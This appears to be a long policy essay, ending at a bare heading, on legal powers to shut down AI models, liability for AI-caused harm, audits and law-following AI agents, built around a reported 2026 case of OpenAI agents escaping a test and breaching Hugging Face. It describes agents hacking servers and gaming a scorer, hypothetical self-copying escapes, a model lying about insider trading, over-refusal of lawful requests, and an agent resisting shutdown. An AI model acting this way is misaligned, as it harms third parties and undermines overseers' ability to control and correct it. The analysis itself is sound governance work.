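Two federal bills would create a shutdown power. Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) in the U.S. House on 23 July. The bill would require developers with at least $500 million in annual revenue from their most expensive models to maintain the ability to stop those models. After an incident, the Secretary of Homeland Security could order measures up to a full shutdown, and a company that disobeyed could have to pay up to $20 million a day.

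The power applies only after an incident has occurred "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing". (Red-teaming means attacking a system to find its weaknesses.) A news report republished by the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu linked the bill to OpenAI's disclosure that its models had escaped a test, but the exception for testing might exclude that incident. OpenAI could argue that everything the agents did was part of the test, and the government could reply that a test ends when agents break into somebody else's servers. Congress could settle this by limiting the exception to behaviour that stays inside the test environment.

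Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary of Commerce could act before any harm occurred, and could restrict a model used only inside the company. But the threshold is much higher, since the model would have to present an imminent risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. An agent that was quietly copying itself might not meet this test until it was too late to find every copy.

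Congress could not sensibly pass both bills as written. Under the FRONTIER Act, any federal official, including the president, could restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk only through that act. Homeland Security's separate power would therefore be open to challenge in the most serious cases.

### Powers and duties in Europe and Britain

The European Commission can require the provider of a general-purpose model to reduce a serious risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model, and can fine a provider that refuses. The AI Act gives the Commission this power over models on the European market, so it is doubtful whether it could stop a model that a company uses only internally. National authorities can order companies to withdraw dangerous AI products, but may give them up to 15 working days to do so.

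Article 14 of the AI Act also requires human oversight of "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants. Providers must design these systems so that a person can understand their limits, override their output and stop them safely. The organisation using the system must assign oversight to someone with the necessary training and authority. These rules were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed them to 2 December 2027 for most high-risk uses and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as lifts.

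Article 14 applies to particular uses of AI, not to the underlying model. A recruitment firm will need a stop button for its screening software, for example, but that button would not stop an agent that had escaped from the developer that supplied the model.

Britain has no law that expressly lets a minister or regulator shut down an AI model, and its AI Security Institute can only advise. In a severe emergency, ministers could make temporary regulations under the Civil Contingencies Act 2004, which covers threats of serious damage to human welfare, the environment or national security. They would have to show that the regulations were urgent and that existing law might not be enough. Ministers would find this test hard to meet early on, when an escaped system had done little damage and was easiest to stop.

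### A system that copies itself to two countries

Suppose that in December 2026 an AI agent at a Californian company copies its model to rented servers in Germany and Britain, and nobody is hurt. The agent pays for the servers with money it has earned online, so it looks like an ordinary customer. The company sells the model in Europe and has signed the EU code.

| Time | What happens | Who can act | Missing authority |
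|---|---|---|---|
| Monday, 02:00 | The agent starts both copies | Nobody, because nobody knows | No law makes hosting companies check whether a customer is an AI system |
| Tuesday, 09:00 | The company finds out and stops the agent on its own machines | The company | No American official has an express power to order this if the company refuses |
| Tuesday, 11:00 | The company's lawyers decide whom to tell | The EU's AI Office, which must hear within five days | California may require no report without an injury, New York's law has not started, and Britain has no equivalent |
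| Tuesday, 15:00 | Officials in Washington, Brussels, Berlin and London compare notes | Each government, on its own territory | No law or treaty names a leader |
| Tuesday, 18:00 | The German host closes the account after a phone call | The host, under its contract | The Commission's power covers the model's provider, not a host that rents out servers |
| Wednesday, 10:00 | The British host refuses to act without a court order | A judge, if the company sues or the police suspect a crime | No British official has an express power to order the host to stop an AI system |
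| Friday, 16:00 | The British host complies, but its records show a large transfer to an unknown server | Investigators, if the next host cooperates | Nobody has a duty to warn other hosts or to certify that no copies remain |

Wednesday's gap is probably the most dangerous. The police may struggle to name a suspect because no person rented the server, and each hour of delay gives the agent time to make another copy. The American bills would not help much, because orders under both would go to the company behind the model, which by Tuesday morning has done everything it can on its own machines. A FRONTIER order would also bind people who knowingly act together with the developer, but not a British host renting space to a stranger.

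Legislators could give a named official the power to make any hosting provider in the country suspend a particular server for, say, 72 hours. A judge would have to approve any extension. Governments could also agree to act on each other's requests. The Budapest Convention on Cybercrime already provides a network of contacts available day and night, and lets countries ask each other to preserve computer data quickly. But a host can preserve data while leaving the program running, so the agreement would have to cover suspension too. A mistaken order would take innocent customers offline, which is a reason to compensate them and keep the first order short.

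### Keeping emergency powers temporary

An official who can stop a model within hours could also use this power against a company that has annoyed the government. Even an honest official may find reasons to keep emergency powers after the danger has passed.

The Roman Republic tried to solve this problem with the dictatorship. In a crisis, one of the two consuls, the Republic's highest elected officials, named a dictator to carry out a specific task, such as winning a war, within six months. The consul normally chose somebody else, so the person who declared the emergency did not receive the power. According to the historian Livy, Cincinnatus won his war in 458 BC and resigned on the sixteenth day. The system worked for centuries, but in 82 BC the general Sulla became dictator with no time limit after capturing Rome, and in 44 BC Julius Caesar became dictator for life. The six-month limit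 was little use once the dictator had an army and nobody could enforce it.

In *State of Exception* (2003), the philosopher Giorgio Agamben argues that modern governments have turned emergency rule into a normal way of governing. They suspend the law to protect it, then fail to restore it. His examples include the decree of February 1933 that suspended civil liberties in Germany and remained in force until the Nazis fell twelve years later. Agamben considers the closest Roman precedent for such rule to be the *iustitium*, a suspension of the law itself, rather than the dictatorship, which was a legal office with defined powers. Improvising the shutdown of an AI system because no statute covers it would be closer to the *iustitium*, so Agamben's critique gives legislators a reason to define the power before an emergency.

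Agamben's broader claim is too strong. Most of the temporary powers in Britain's Coronavirus Act expired on schedule after two years. In February 2020, Agamben called the pandemic an invention, which suggests that suspicion of emergency powers can lead someone to deny a real emergency. But American experience supports part of his critique. Under a 1976 law, a national emergency lapses unless the president renews it each year, and presidents have kept renewing the one Jimmy Carter declared over Iran in 1979. Congress can vote to end an emergency, but the president can veto that decision.

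The FRONTIER Act has a similar weakness. A provisional order would lapse after 45 days at most and a final order after 90, but the Secretary of Commerce could renew a final order any number of times with a new written finding. Congress would receive a copy within three days but would not have to approve it. The AI Kill Switch Act sets no expiry date for orders. Britain's Civil Contingencies Act is stricter, since emergency regulations lapse after 30 days, or sooner if Parliament does not approve them within seven days of receiving them. Ministers can make new regulations but need Parliament's approval each time.

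Court review is a separate safeguard. Under the Kill Switch Act, a company could challenge an order in a federal appeals court within 60 days but would have to obey it in the meantime. The FRONTIER Act would let a company request a hearing before the Commerce Department, but courts could review a provisional order only on constitutional grounds until a final order replaced it. A company could lose weeks of business before a judge examined the evidence. It is reasonable to make companies obey an order while they challenge it, because they can switch a model back on but nobody may be able to recall an escaped copy, and a judge could still hear the case within a few days.

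Time limits on orders carry their own risk with AI, because an escaped system could stay inactive until an order lapsed. Officials who had seen nothing for three months might struggle to justify renewing it. A legislature could allow for this by letting officials renew an order once and requiring a vote for any further extension. Legislators could hear secret evidence in private, and 180 days would normally be long enough to arrange the vote.

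## Who answers for harm when an AI system acts on its own

Stopping an AI agent does not repair the damage it has done. Hugging Face could not recover the costs of the July 2026 breach from the agents, because they own nothing. Making an AI system pay for the harm it causes would first require treating it as a legal person. For now, compensation has to come from people or companies.

Payment is only part of accountability, which in Bovens's scheme also requires disclosure and justification. OpenAI partly met the disclosure requirement. It revealed its role on 21 July, five days after Hugging Face announced the break-in, and later published a technical report and let outside investigators examine its records. But OpenAI largely decided for itself how much to reveal, and Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, argue that the case shows a need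 for better rules on sharing information. OpenAI did less to justify its conduct, and an article in Lawfare points out that its first account described neither negligence nor a misconfigured sandbox. The courts will now decide the consequences.

### Whether there is a responsibility gap

In 2004 the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that machines that learn create a "responsibility gap":

1. People are responsible for what a machine does only if they can predict and control its behaviour.
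2. A machine that learns from experience can behave in ways that neither its manufacturer nor its operator could predict.
3. Nobody is therefore responsible for some of the harm it causes.

Matthias concluded that society must either give up such machines or accept that its usual ways of assigning responsibility will not cover them.

The second step fits the Hugging Face breach well. OpenAI could not have predicted which flaws its agents would find or whose servers they would attack. But the first step is too strict, because people are also responsible for the risks they take. Someone who lets a dog that bites run loose in a park is to blame if it bites someone, even though nobody could have predicted whom.

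OpenAI had comparable warnings. In May, researchers from several universities and companies, including OpenAI, published a paper on the ExploitGym test. According to the blog post *Did OpenAI hack Hugging Face or didn't they?*, the paper reported that GPT-5.5 had captured 210 flags (hidden pieces of text that prove a break-in), but that 90 did not count because the model had used a different flaw from the one assigned. OpenAI also resumed its tests two days after finding that agents had taken over the package store. People made that decision and can answer for it, but OpenAI had no legal duty to stop the tests after such a warning, and no named person had the job of deciding whether to stop them.

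The gap is more real when it comes to punishment. Just Security notes that criminal law assumes a human agent who can be held responsible, while generative AI can cause harm without any clearly blameworthy individual. The philosopher John Danaher calls this a "retribution gap", in which people want to punish someone but nobody deserves it. According to the law firm Alston & Bird (2026), a person who knowingly broke into another organisation's systems this way would clearly be committing a crime. Mishcon de Reya's *OpenAI's autonomous AI intrusion into Hugging Face* suggests that Britain's Computer Misuse Act 1990 may not cover someone who negligently or recklessly releases a system able to do such harm. Parliament could address this by making reckless release an offence, which would punish people for their own decision rather than the agent's.

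Compensation does not depend on blame in the same way, so legislators can decide in advance who pays. California took a first step with section 1714.46 of its Civil Code, in force since January 2026, which bars defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The section does not itself make anyone liable. The victim still needs a separate legal basis for the claim, and the defendant can still dispute causation or argue that nobody could have foreseen the harm.

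### Four ways to assign liability

Four rules could do this work. They are easiest to tell apart when the harm is simple, such as a neighbour's broken wall.

- **Negligence:** A bakery never checks the brakes on its van, and the van rolls into the wall. The bakery pays because it failed to take reasonable care.
- **Product liability:** The bakery checked everything, but the manufacturer sold the van with defective brakes. The manufacturer pays, often even if it was careful.
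- **Strict liability:** A quarry uses explosives, and the blast cracks the wall. The quarry pays however careful it was, because courts treat blasting as abnormally dangerous.
- **Employer's liability:** The bakery's driver hits the wall while delivering bread. The bakery pays for the driver's carelessness even if it hired and trained the driver well.

Hugging Face is the obvious plaintiff in a lawsuit over the breach. The owners of the four accounts that agents entered on other services could also sue, although their losses appear to be small. The table applies each rule, along with the laws against hacking, to a claim by Hugging Face under American law.

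| Rule | What Hugging Face would have to prove | OpenAI's likely defence |
|---|---|---|
| Negligence | OpenAI failed to take reasonable precautions against a foreseeable break-in, and this caused the loss | Nobody knew about the flaws in the package store, and the loss was purely financial |
| Product liability | OpenAI supplied a defective product that caused the loss | The model that led the attack was never on sale, and the loss was purely financial |
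| Strict liability | Testing AI agents' hacking ability is abnormally dangerous even with reasonable care | Proper isolation makes such tests safe, and nobody was physically hurt |
| Employer's liability | The agents were doing OpenAI's work when they broke in | Software is a tool and not an employee, and the attack was outside its instructions |
| Hacking laws | OpenAI knowingly or intentionally accessed the servers, or caused the agents to do so | Nobody at OpenAI knew about the attack or intended it |

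Negligence looks like the best of the four on the facts. As Independent Tribune's *When AI goes rogue* explains, a plaintiff would have to show that the developer failed to take precautions against foreseeable harm, and each new incident makes the next one easier to foresee. The bigger obstacle is that American courts usually reject negligence claims between strangers for purely financial loss. If a careless lorry driver blocks a bridge, for example, the shops on the far side generally cannot recover their lost sales. Hugging Face would therefore have to persuade a court that the agents had damaged its property, and courts disagree about whether property damage includes harm to data and compromised servers.

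OpenAI would also have trouble using all its defences at once. Its best answer to a strict liability claim is that ordinary care would have made the tests safe. But the tests were not safe, so that argument comes close to admitting negligence.

Employer's liability suits AI agents better than it might seem, because employers often have to pay even when an employee broke the rules, provided the employee was trying to do the job. The agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to help them fool the scorer of their exercises, which is more like a salesman bribing a customer to make a sale than a driver taking the company van on holiday. But courts have so far treated software as a tool, so a legislature would probably have to extend the rule to AI agents. It would also have to decide what counts as wrongdoing by an agent that may have no intentions. The law professors Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin suggest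 judging AI agents by objective standards, such as what a reasonable person would have done in their place.

A legislature could also impose strict liability for harm caused by hacking tests, so that victims would not have to prove what happened inside a company whose records they cannot see. But developers run these tests to find out how dangerous a model is, and if only the tests carried strict liability, a developer could save money by testing less and releasing the model anyway. The same rule should therefore cover harm after release.

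The laws against hacking avoid the problem of financial loss. California's law lets a victim recover the cost of checking whether an intruder altered its systems. But these laws were written for human intruders. The federal Computer Fraud and Abuse Act requires intent, and Mondaq's *When AI Becomes the Hacker* notes that no human at OpenAI intended to hack Hugging Face. The act also rules out civil claims for negligent software design, and OpenAI could describe its mistake in roughly those terms.

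### The lawsuits over the breach

On 29 September, a non-profit called Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST) sued OpenAI in San Francisco. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026) gives the fullest account of the complaint. LASST alleges that OpenAI broke California's hacking law by knowingly causing AI agents to access Hugging Face's computers, and it relies on section 1714.46 to stop OpenAI from blaming the agents. To show that OpenAI acted knowingly, LASST argues that the company's employees or officers acted "either with actual knowledge or in willful blindness" (Lotz, 2026, *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*).

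Wilful blindness means deliberately avoiding proof of something one strongly suspects. The evidence that OpenAI's responders rebuilt the package store before the tests resumed suggests carelessness more than wilful blindness, since they seem to have thought they had fixed the problem. But *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) cites a *New York Times* report that executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months earlier. LASST's case will be much stronger if it can show that those warnings described this danger.

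LASST was not hacked, so it also has to show that the breach harmed it. It says its staff diverted dozens of hours from other projects to brief regulators and the public. California's Supreme Court accepted a similar argument from a doctors' association in 2023. LASST is seeking court orders, not damages. One order would forbid OpenAI from "knowingly" accessing computers without authorisation through its agents. Even if LASST won that order, the next case might depend on whether OpenAI had acted knowingly. OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit".

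California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, has more power to act. MLex's *US state AGs tell OpenAI to preserve materials* (2026) reported that 15 state attorneys general told OpenAI in August to preserve its records. Bonta opened a formal investigation that month and followed it with a subpoena, according to the California Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026). He sued on 16 November. Boone's *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (2026) reports that Bonta calls OpenAI a "public nuisance" and wants a judge to make it change its practices and give up any profits from the risky ones.

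A public nuisance is an unreasonable interference with a right the whole public shares, such as safe use of a road. Lawyers have extended the idea to dangerous products, with mixed results. Such claims succeeded against lead paint makers in California but failed against an opioid manufacturer in Oklahoma. Bonta's other main claim, that OpenAI deceived the public about safety, may be easier to win because people wrote OpenAI's promises, so a court doesn't have to decide whether an AI agent's intentions count as the company's.

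In The Straits Times' *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* (2026), Bonta describes the breach as one of "80 known incidents", while an OpenAI spokesman objects that the suit singles out the company for a problem that every major lab has. The objection has some merit as a criticism of Bonta's priorities, since Anthropic and Meta had breaches too, but it is a weak defence in court because other companies' breaches do not excuse OpenAI's.

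Hugging Face itself had not sued by early October. LASST's founder, Tyler Whitmer, attributes this to "structural reasons" but doesn't say what they are. Hugging Face may have commercial reasons. Nvidia has bought it for $19.93 billion, according to ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *EVOX Productions v. Stability AI*, and OpenAI is a major buyer of Nvidia's chips. Whatever the reason, a system that relies on victims to sue will miss cases where the victim does business with the company that harmed it, so public officials need the power to sue as well.

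The lawsuits may also discourage companies from disclosing incidents. LASST took much of its evidence from OpenAI's own technical report and from the outside investigation that OpenAI had allowed. Other companies may conclude that they should publish less about incidents, or not look for them. American aviation regulators encourage disclosure by waiving penalties for pilots who promptly report certain accidental violations. Legislators could similarly reduce fines for AI developers that report incidents quickly, while leaving victims free to claim compensation.

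### Europe's new rules for defective products

The European Union's new Product Liability Directive is due to apply to products that companies place on the market from 9 December 2026. It counts software, including AI systems, as a product. A claimant must prove that a defect in the product caused damage, but not that the company was careless. If the case is too technical to prove fully, the court may presume that the product was defective or that the defect caused the damage, as long as what it presumes is likely. A court can also order a company to disclose evidence, and can presume a defect if the company refuses.

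The directive's preamble addresses Matthias's problem. A manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour remains liable for the harm that behaviour causes. However, unless a country has removed this defence, the manufacturer can escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time. Developers may rely heavily on this defence, because nobody can yet read a model's goals from its weights.

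The directive would not have helped Hugging Face even if the breach had happened a year later. Only individuals can claim, and only for death, injury, damage to property, or the loss of data that they do not use for work. A family could claim for photographs that an AI agent wiped, but a bakery could not claim for its accounts. The directive also covers only products that have reached the market, which excludes a model that a developer is still testing internally.

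In 2022 the European Commission proposed a second law for such cases, the AI Liability Directive, which would have covered negligence claims by companies as well as individuals. Courts could have presumed the causal link if a claimant showed that a company had breached a duty of care and that the breach had probably influenced what its AI did. They could also have ordered disclosure of evidence about high-risk systems. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. Businesses harmed by AI therefore still depend on each country's negligence law, and must often prove what happened inside a model that only its developer can examine.

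### Why liability fails for very large harms

Liability makes companies careful by making them pay for harm, but this stops working once the harm exceeds what they can pay. Suppose a firm with $1 billion in assets runs an AI system that has a 1% chance of causing $10 billion in harm. The expected harm is $100 million, but the firm can pay at most $1 billion, so its expected payment is only $10 million.

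- Expected harm to everyone: 1% × $10 billion = $100 million
- Expected payment by the firm: 1% × $1 billion = $10 million

If a safety measure costing $30 million would remove the risk, society would be $70 million better off. But the firm would spend $30 million to save itself only $10 million, so it has a financial reason to skip the measure. Economists call this the judgment-proof problem.

OpenAI could pay for many breaches like Hugging Face's, since Basu reports that it was seeking investment at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion. A small developer that adapts somebody else's model is more likely to be unable to pay, as is a subsidiary with few assets that a large developer uses for its riskiest work. A liability shield like the one planned in Delaware for AI-run companies could also leave harm uncompensated. For the worst harms, even $1.4 trillion is too little, and if people permanently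 lost control of AI systems, there might be no court left to order payment.

Compulsory insurance is one remedy. If the firm in the example had to insure itself for the full $10 billion, an insurer would charge at least $100 million. The insurer should be willing to cut the premium by far more than $30 million if the firm adopted the safety measure, so the measure would now pay for itself. The insurer would also have its own reason to inspect the firm.

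Insurers can cover harm from AI only if they can estimate the risk, and they have no history of AI disasters to learn from. The *Financial Times* reported in November 2025 that several large insurers had asked American regulators for permission to exclude AI from ordinary business policies. The American nuclear industry partly gets around this problem by pooling risk. Each reactor's operator buys about $500 million of private cover, and after a larger accident all the operators contribute to a shared pool, which brings the total to about $16 billion. AI developers could build a similar pool, which would give them a reason to care about each other's safety. But American law caps the nuclear industry's liability near the size of the pool, so the public still bears the risk of any damage beyond that.

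The law professor Gabriel Weil proposes that courts collect damages for the risk of an AI catastrophe before one happens. When an AI system causes a modest harm that could easily have been a catastrophe, courts would add punitive damages, meaning payments beyond the victim's loss, to reflect that larger harm. American courts normally require malice or recklessness before they award punitive damages, but Weil would remove that requirement in these cases.

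In this example, the firm's expected payment falls $90 million short of the expected harm. Suppose the firm also has a 20% chance of a near miss that does $1 million of damage. A court could close the shortfall by charging $450 million for the near miss, since 20% of $450 million is $90 million. The firm could afford this and would have reason to buy the safety measure. But if the chance of a near miss were only 5%, the payment would have to be $1.8 billion, which the firm does not have. Weil's method therefore works only for catastrophes that near misses tend to precede.

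Under the proposal, an award of $450 million would be 450 times the damage, but the US Supreme Court has indicated that punitive damages should rarely reach ten times. The Court did uphold an award more than 500 times the victim's loss in 1993, partly because the defendant's scheme could have done far more harm. The harder problem is that a jury would have to estimate the chance of a disaster that never happened. Experts disagree about such chances by a factor of ten or more, so awards would vary just as much. Large penalties for near misses would also give companies a strong reason to hide them.

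Weil's plan is still worth trying alongside insurance for harms up to the tens of billions. For larger harms, money paid afterwards cannot be the main safeguard, and legislators have to rely on oversight before anything goes wrong.

### Identifying whose agent it is

A victim also has to know whom to sue. If OpenAI had kept quiet, Hugging Face might never have found out whose agents had attacked it.

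Alan Chan and colleagues suggested in *IDs for AI Systems* (2024) that AI agents carry identifiers, much as cars carry number plates. A registration scheme based on this idea could work as follows:

1. A company registers an agent and names the party responsible for it.
2. The registry issues a digital certificate that is hard to forge.
3. The agent presents the certificate when it uses a website or makes a payment, and the website keeps a record.
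4. If the agent causes harm, the victim takes the record to the registry or a court, which identifies the responsible party.

The registry could require proof of insurance before registering an agent, so that the party it names can also pay for harm. No registry this broad exists yet. The EU's AI Act will require developers to register most high-risk systems, but not each agent that someone runs.

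Identifiers would help most with ordinary accidents, such as a purchasing agent that orders goods its owner never pays for. They would help much less with an escaped agent, which could use stolen credentials, as OpenAI's agents did, or pretend to be a person. Websites could require everyone to prove they are human, but people would then lose their anonymity. Requiring hosting companies to verify who rents large amounts of computing power would be less intrusive. An agent would then need a real person's identity, as well as money, to copy itself to a rented server.

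### The White House Accord

The most prominent attempt at oversight before harm in the United States is voluntary. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes its four layers of control:

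1. Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and use, and companies make sure that models do not hack into systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that someone fixes the problems they reveal.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors receives reports from all of them and ensures that the company acts.

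In December the companies agreed to deadlines, which the accord had not set. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, reports that by 31 December 2026 each must form its internal team, hire an auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027 each must have minimum internal standards for those controls and should "aim" to hold a meeting of the board committee. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. There are also no stated penalties, according to The News International's *Can Trump's voluntary AI safety agreement be enforced?* (2026), although Trump called the accord "morally binding".

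A voluntary agreement has some advantages. The companies signed this one about two months after the first disclosures, while Congress had passed none of its AI safety bills. Nobody yet knows the best way to audit a frontier model, so it helps that companies can revise a promise more easily than legislators can amend a statute. Trump's AI adviser David Sacks said the companies were "accepting responsibility". Dario Amodei of Anthropic, who has argued for slowing AI development, called the accord only "a start", and the companies acknowledged in its text that governments might eventually turn the measures into law.

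The promises may also have some legal force despite the lack of penalties. A company that publicly promises an audit and skips it could face a claim for deceiving consumers, one of the claims Bonta is already making against OpenAI. In a negligence case, a victim could point to the accord as evidence of what the industry considers reasonable care.

The record of earlier promises is mixed. In 2023, leading AI companies made eight voluntary commitments to the Biden White House. Jennifer Wang and colleagues later scored 16 companies on what they had publicly disclosed about keeping those commitments. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%. The average was 53% overall and only 17% for securing model weights. Some companies may have done more than they disclosed, but outsiders can't confirm it.

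The new accord is weakest on auditors. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, points out that it does not define who is qualified to audit, what independence means or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two companies could therefore keep the same promise with audits of very different quality. Desai's firm sells AI audits and would benefit from accreditation rules, but the criticism is sound. An auditor who helped design a company's controls, or who hopes to be hired again, has a reason to be lenient.

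There is good evidence from pollution auditing that auditors' conflicts of interest matter and that regulators can fix them. The economist Esther Duflo and colleagues ran a two-year experiment on audits of several hundred factories in Gujarat, India. Normally, each factory chose and paid its own auditor, and auditors routinely reported emissions just below the legal limit when true emissions were higher. For half the factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. Those auditors reported far more honestly, and the factories cut their pollution.

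AI safety is harder to measure than smoke. Few firms can audit a frontier model, so assigning auditors at random might mean choosing between two or three candidates. Central payment and spot checks would still be possible, and the six companies could adopt both voluntarily before the first audits begin. If they refused, Congress could write the four layers into law and add a deadline for the auditor's report and a fine for missing it, both of which the accord lacks.

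## Making AI agents obey the law

Liability and audits pressure the companies behind an AI agent and leave it to them to make the agent behave. Some legal scholars also want legislators to regulate the agent's design, so that the agent refuses to break the law even when its user or owner orders it to.

### Henchmen and law-followers

*Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan et al., 2025) contrasts two kinds of loyal agent. An "AI henchman" treats the law only as a source of risk to its principal, the person it works for. It pays suppliers on time because a lawsuit would be expensive, but it will forge an invoice if it expects nobody to notice. A law-following AI works just as hard for its principal within the law, but refuses to forge the invoice however unlikely it is to be caught.

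In legal philosophy, Oliver Wendell Holmes described a "bad man" who cares about the law only because of what courts might do to him. H. L. A. Hart replied that many people take an "internal point of view", using legal rules as standards for their own conduct. An AI agent does not need any inner attitude to the law, as long as it reliably acts like someone who accepts it.

O'Keefe and colleagues give priority to the central parts of criminal and constitutional law and the basic law on civil wrongs, rather than asking AI agents to obey every law perfectly. They think the case is strongest where agents exercise government power. O'Keefe's 2022 post, *Law Following AI 1 Sequence Introduction and Structure*, had already limited the idea to a defined set of rules. A commenter objected that an AI that follows human preferences will obey an obviously good law anyway. But that depends on whose preferences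 the AI follows, since a fraudster's agent would help with the fraud.

Developers could instead train agents to follow ethical principles the company chooses, as they already do to some extent. But companies' choices can be controversial, as when Google's Gemini generated images of racially diverse German soldiers from 1943. Voters can elect people to repeal a law they dislike, but they have no say over a company's principles. Courts can also settle disagreements about what a law means.

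### Duties without rights

The law does not currently impose duties on AI systems. O'Keefe and colleagues want it to treat AI agents as "legal actors", which means that it would recognise their actions as their own and impose duties on them. AI agents would not need any rights to have these duties, and whether they should have rights is a separate question. The law already separates rights from duties in the case of babies, who have rights but no legal duties. There are few modern examples of duties without rights, and O'Keefe and colleagues acknowledge that the main historical one is slavery, which they reject as a model.

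Hernandez Delgado (2025), in *The Law-Following AI Framework*, points to a closer precedent in Spain, where the law recognises some entities without making them legal persons. An undivided inheritance, for example, can owe tax. But the inheritance has heirs who want to keep their money, whereas an AI agent has no money to lose.

A duty can still be useful when nobody can punish the agent for breaking it. It gives developers a standard to design for and regulators a standard to test against. It would also help with employer's liability, because a court could point to the duty the agent broke.

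Legislators would enforce AI agents' duty to obey the law through the people and companies that use them. They could fine a company for using an agent that would break the law on its behalf, or require the company to show that an agent obeys the law before giving it sensitive work.

### Three ways to use law in training

Kolt, Caputo and colleagues (2026), in *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI*, survey how developers could build law into AI systems:

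- **Rules:** The agent follows the laws that would apply to a person doing the same job. An agent that builds a website, for example, checks the licence before it copies a photograph.
- **Methods of interpretation:** The agent handles vague instructions as a judge handles a vague statute. If its instructions say "respect privacy" and a user wants the name behind an anonymous account, it looks at similar past cases and at what the instruction is for.
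- **Legal structures:** The agent works under arrangements that people developed for trusting each other. An assistant that manages someone's money stays within the authority it was given, discloses conflicts of interest and asks when it is unsure.

Developers could make AI agents obey the law through training data, written instructions or filters that block unlawful acts. They would have to decide which country's law applies when the user, the server and the victim are in different countries. Kolt and colleagues describe legal compliance as a lower bound, because plenty of harmful conduct is legal.

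Some companies have taken small steps in this direction. OpenAI's published rules for its models require them to comply with applicable laws. According to *Superintelligence and Law* (Kolt, 2026), Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, does not include legal compliance among its "hard constraints". Dario Amodei of Anthropic has said that the state could in principle require every model's constitution to begin with a section that takes precedence over the rest. Kolt suggests this section could be the law.

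### An order to delete records

Suppose an American bakery uses an agent to manage its files. On Monday, a worker who was burned by an oven emails the bakery and threatens to sue. On Tuesday, the manager tells the agent to delete all maintenance records more than a year old. A law-following agent might proceed as follows:

1. **Find the law.** Companies may normally delete old records. But American courts expect them to keep relevant evidence once they can reasonably foresee a lawsuit, and destroying records to obstruct a federal investigation is a crime.
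2. **Apply it to the facts.** The agent has processed Monday's email, and the records would show whether anyone had serviced the oven.
3. **Deal with intent.** The manager may have forgotten the email, in which case the order is careless rather than criminal. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest that an agent could ignore the mental part of an offence and simply avoid the act. Here, that means not destroying evidence that a court is likely to want.
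4. **Prefer what people can undo.** The bakery can delete the records next year, but it may never get them back. The agent therefore deletes the other files, keeps the oven records and tells the manager to ask a lawyer.
5. **Refuse if necessary.** If the manager insists without a good legal reason, the agent still does not delete the records. It also does not contact the worker or the court, since an agent that acted on its own legal theories could do a lot of damage when it was wrong.

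A henchman would estimate how likely the worker's lawyer was to find out. It might even delete the records without mentioning the email, so that the manager could truthfully deny knowing they mattered.

If the law-following agent is too cautious, it will never delete anything, because a lawsuit is always possible. If the manager gives the job to a second agent with no access to the email, that agent will see only a routine clean-up. The bakery's lawyers can reduce this second problem by locking the relevant files so that no person or agent can delete them.

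The most worrying failure would be for the agent to conclude that its own memory is evidence, so nobody may lawfully shut it down. A refusal already reduces people's ability to direct an agent, but it should never reduce their ability to correct or stop it, even if the agent's legal argument is right. The bakery can save a copy of the memory before shutting the agent down.

### Whether current models follow the law

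Most legal tests of AI measure knowledge of the law, which doesn't guarantee that a model will obey it. O'Keefe and colleagues cite LegalBench, on which GPT-4 applied legal rules correctly 82.2% of the time, while the models tested recalled them correctly only 59.2% of the time. Models have improved since then. O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI*, report that when GPT-3.5 sat law school exams in 2022, its grades were B or lower, whereas OpenAI's later model o3 got several A+ grades in 2025.

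In 2023, Jérémy Scheurer and colleagues at Apollo Research had GPT-4 trade shares for a simulated firm that was doing badly. They told the model that management disapproved of insider trading, then gave it a tip about an unannounced merger. It traded on the tip in about three-quarters of the runs and usually gave its manager a false reason afterwards. Telling it not to break the law made this less common but did not eliminate it.

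GPT-4 is now old, but Mythos 5's unsanctioned actions in the British hacking tests showed that the problem remains. Ordinary office work, however, puts agents under much less pressure.

Nils Köbis and colleagues compared AI models with people in experiments published in 2025. Participants could earn more by having a human or a model misreport a die roll or, in a tax game, their income. When the instructions were blatantly dishonest, people carried them out less than half the time, while the models usually obeyed. Explicit prohibitions reduced the models' cheating, especially when the prohibition named the specific act.

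Kolt's research group has built tests for insider trading, deceptive marketing and copyright violations by AI agents. Other benchmarks cover particular laws, such as the EU's data protection rules. Kolt reports that telling an agent to follow the relevant law sometimes helps, but gives no figures. Models may behave better when they detect a test, which would make the test results look too good.

A test should also count the lawful requests that an agent refuses. O'Keefe and colleagues cite OpenAI's results for GPT-4.5, which refused 85% to 99% of requests that broke OpenAI's content rules, depending on the test, but answered only 71% to 85% of acceptable ones. A company whose agent refused a quarter of its lawful requests would soon look for one that was less careful about the law.

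The evidence supports giving agents explicit legal instructions now, because these take little effort to add and seem to help. But a developer's assurance that its agent follows the law is not yet enough reason to let the agent work unsupervised.

### When officials can no longer refuse

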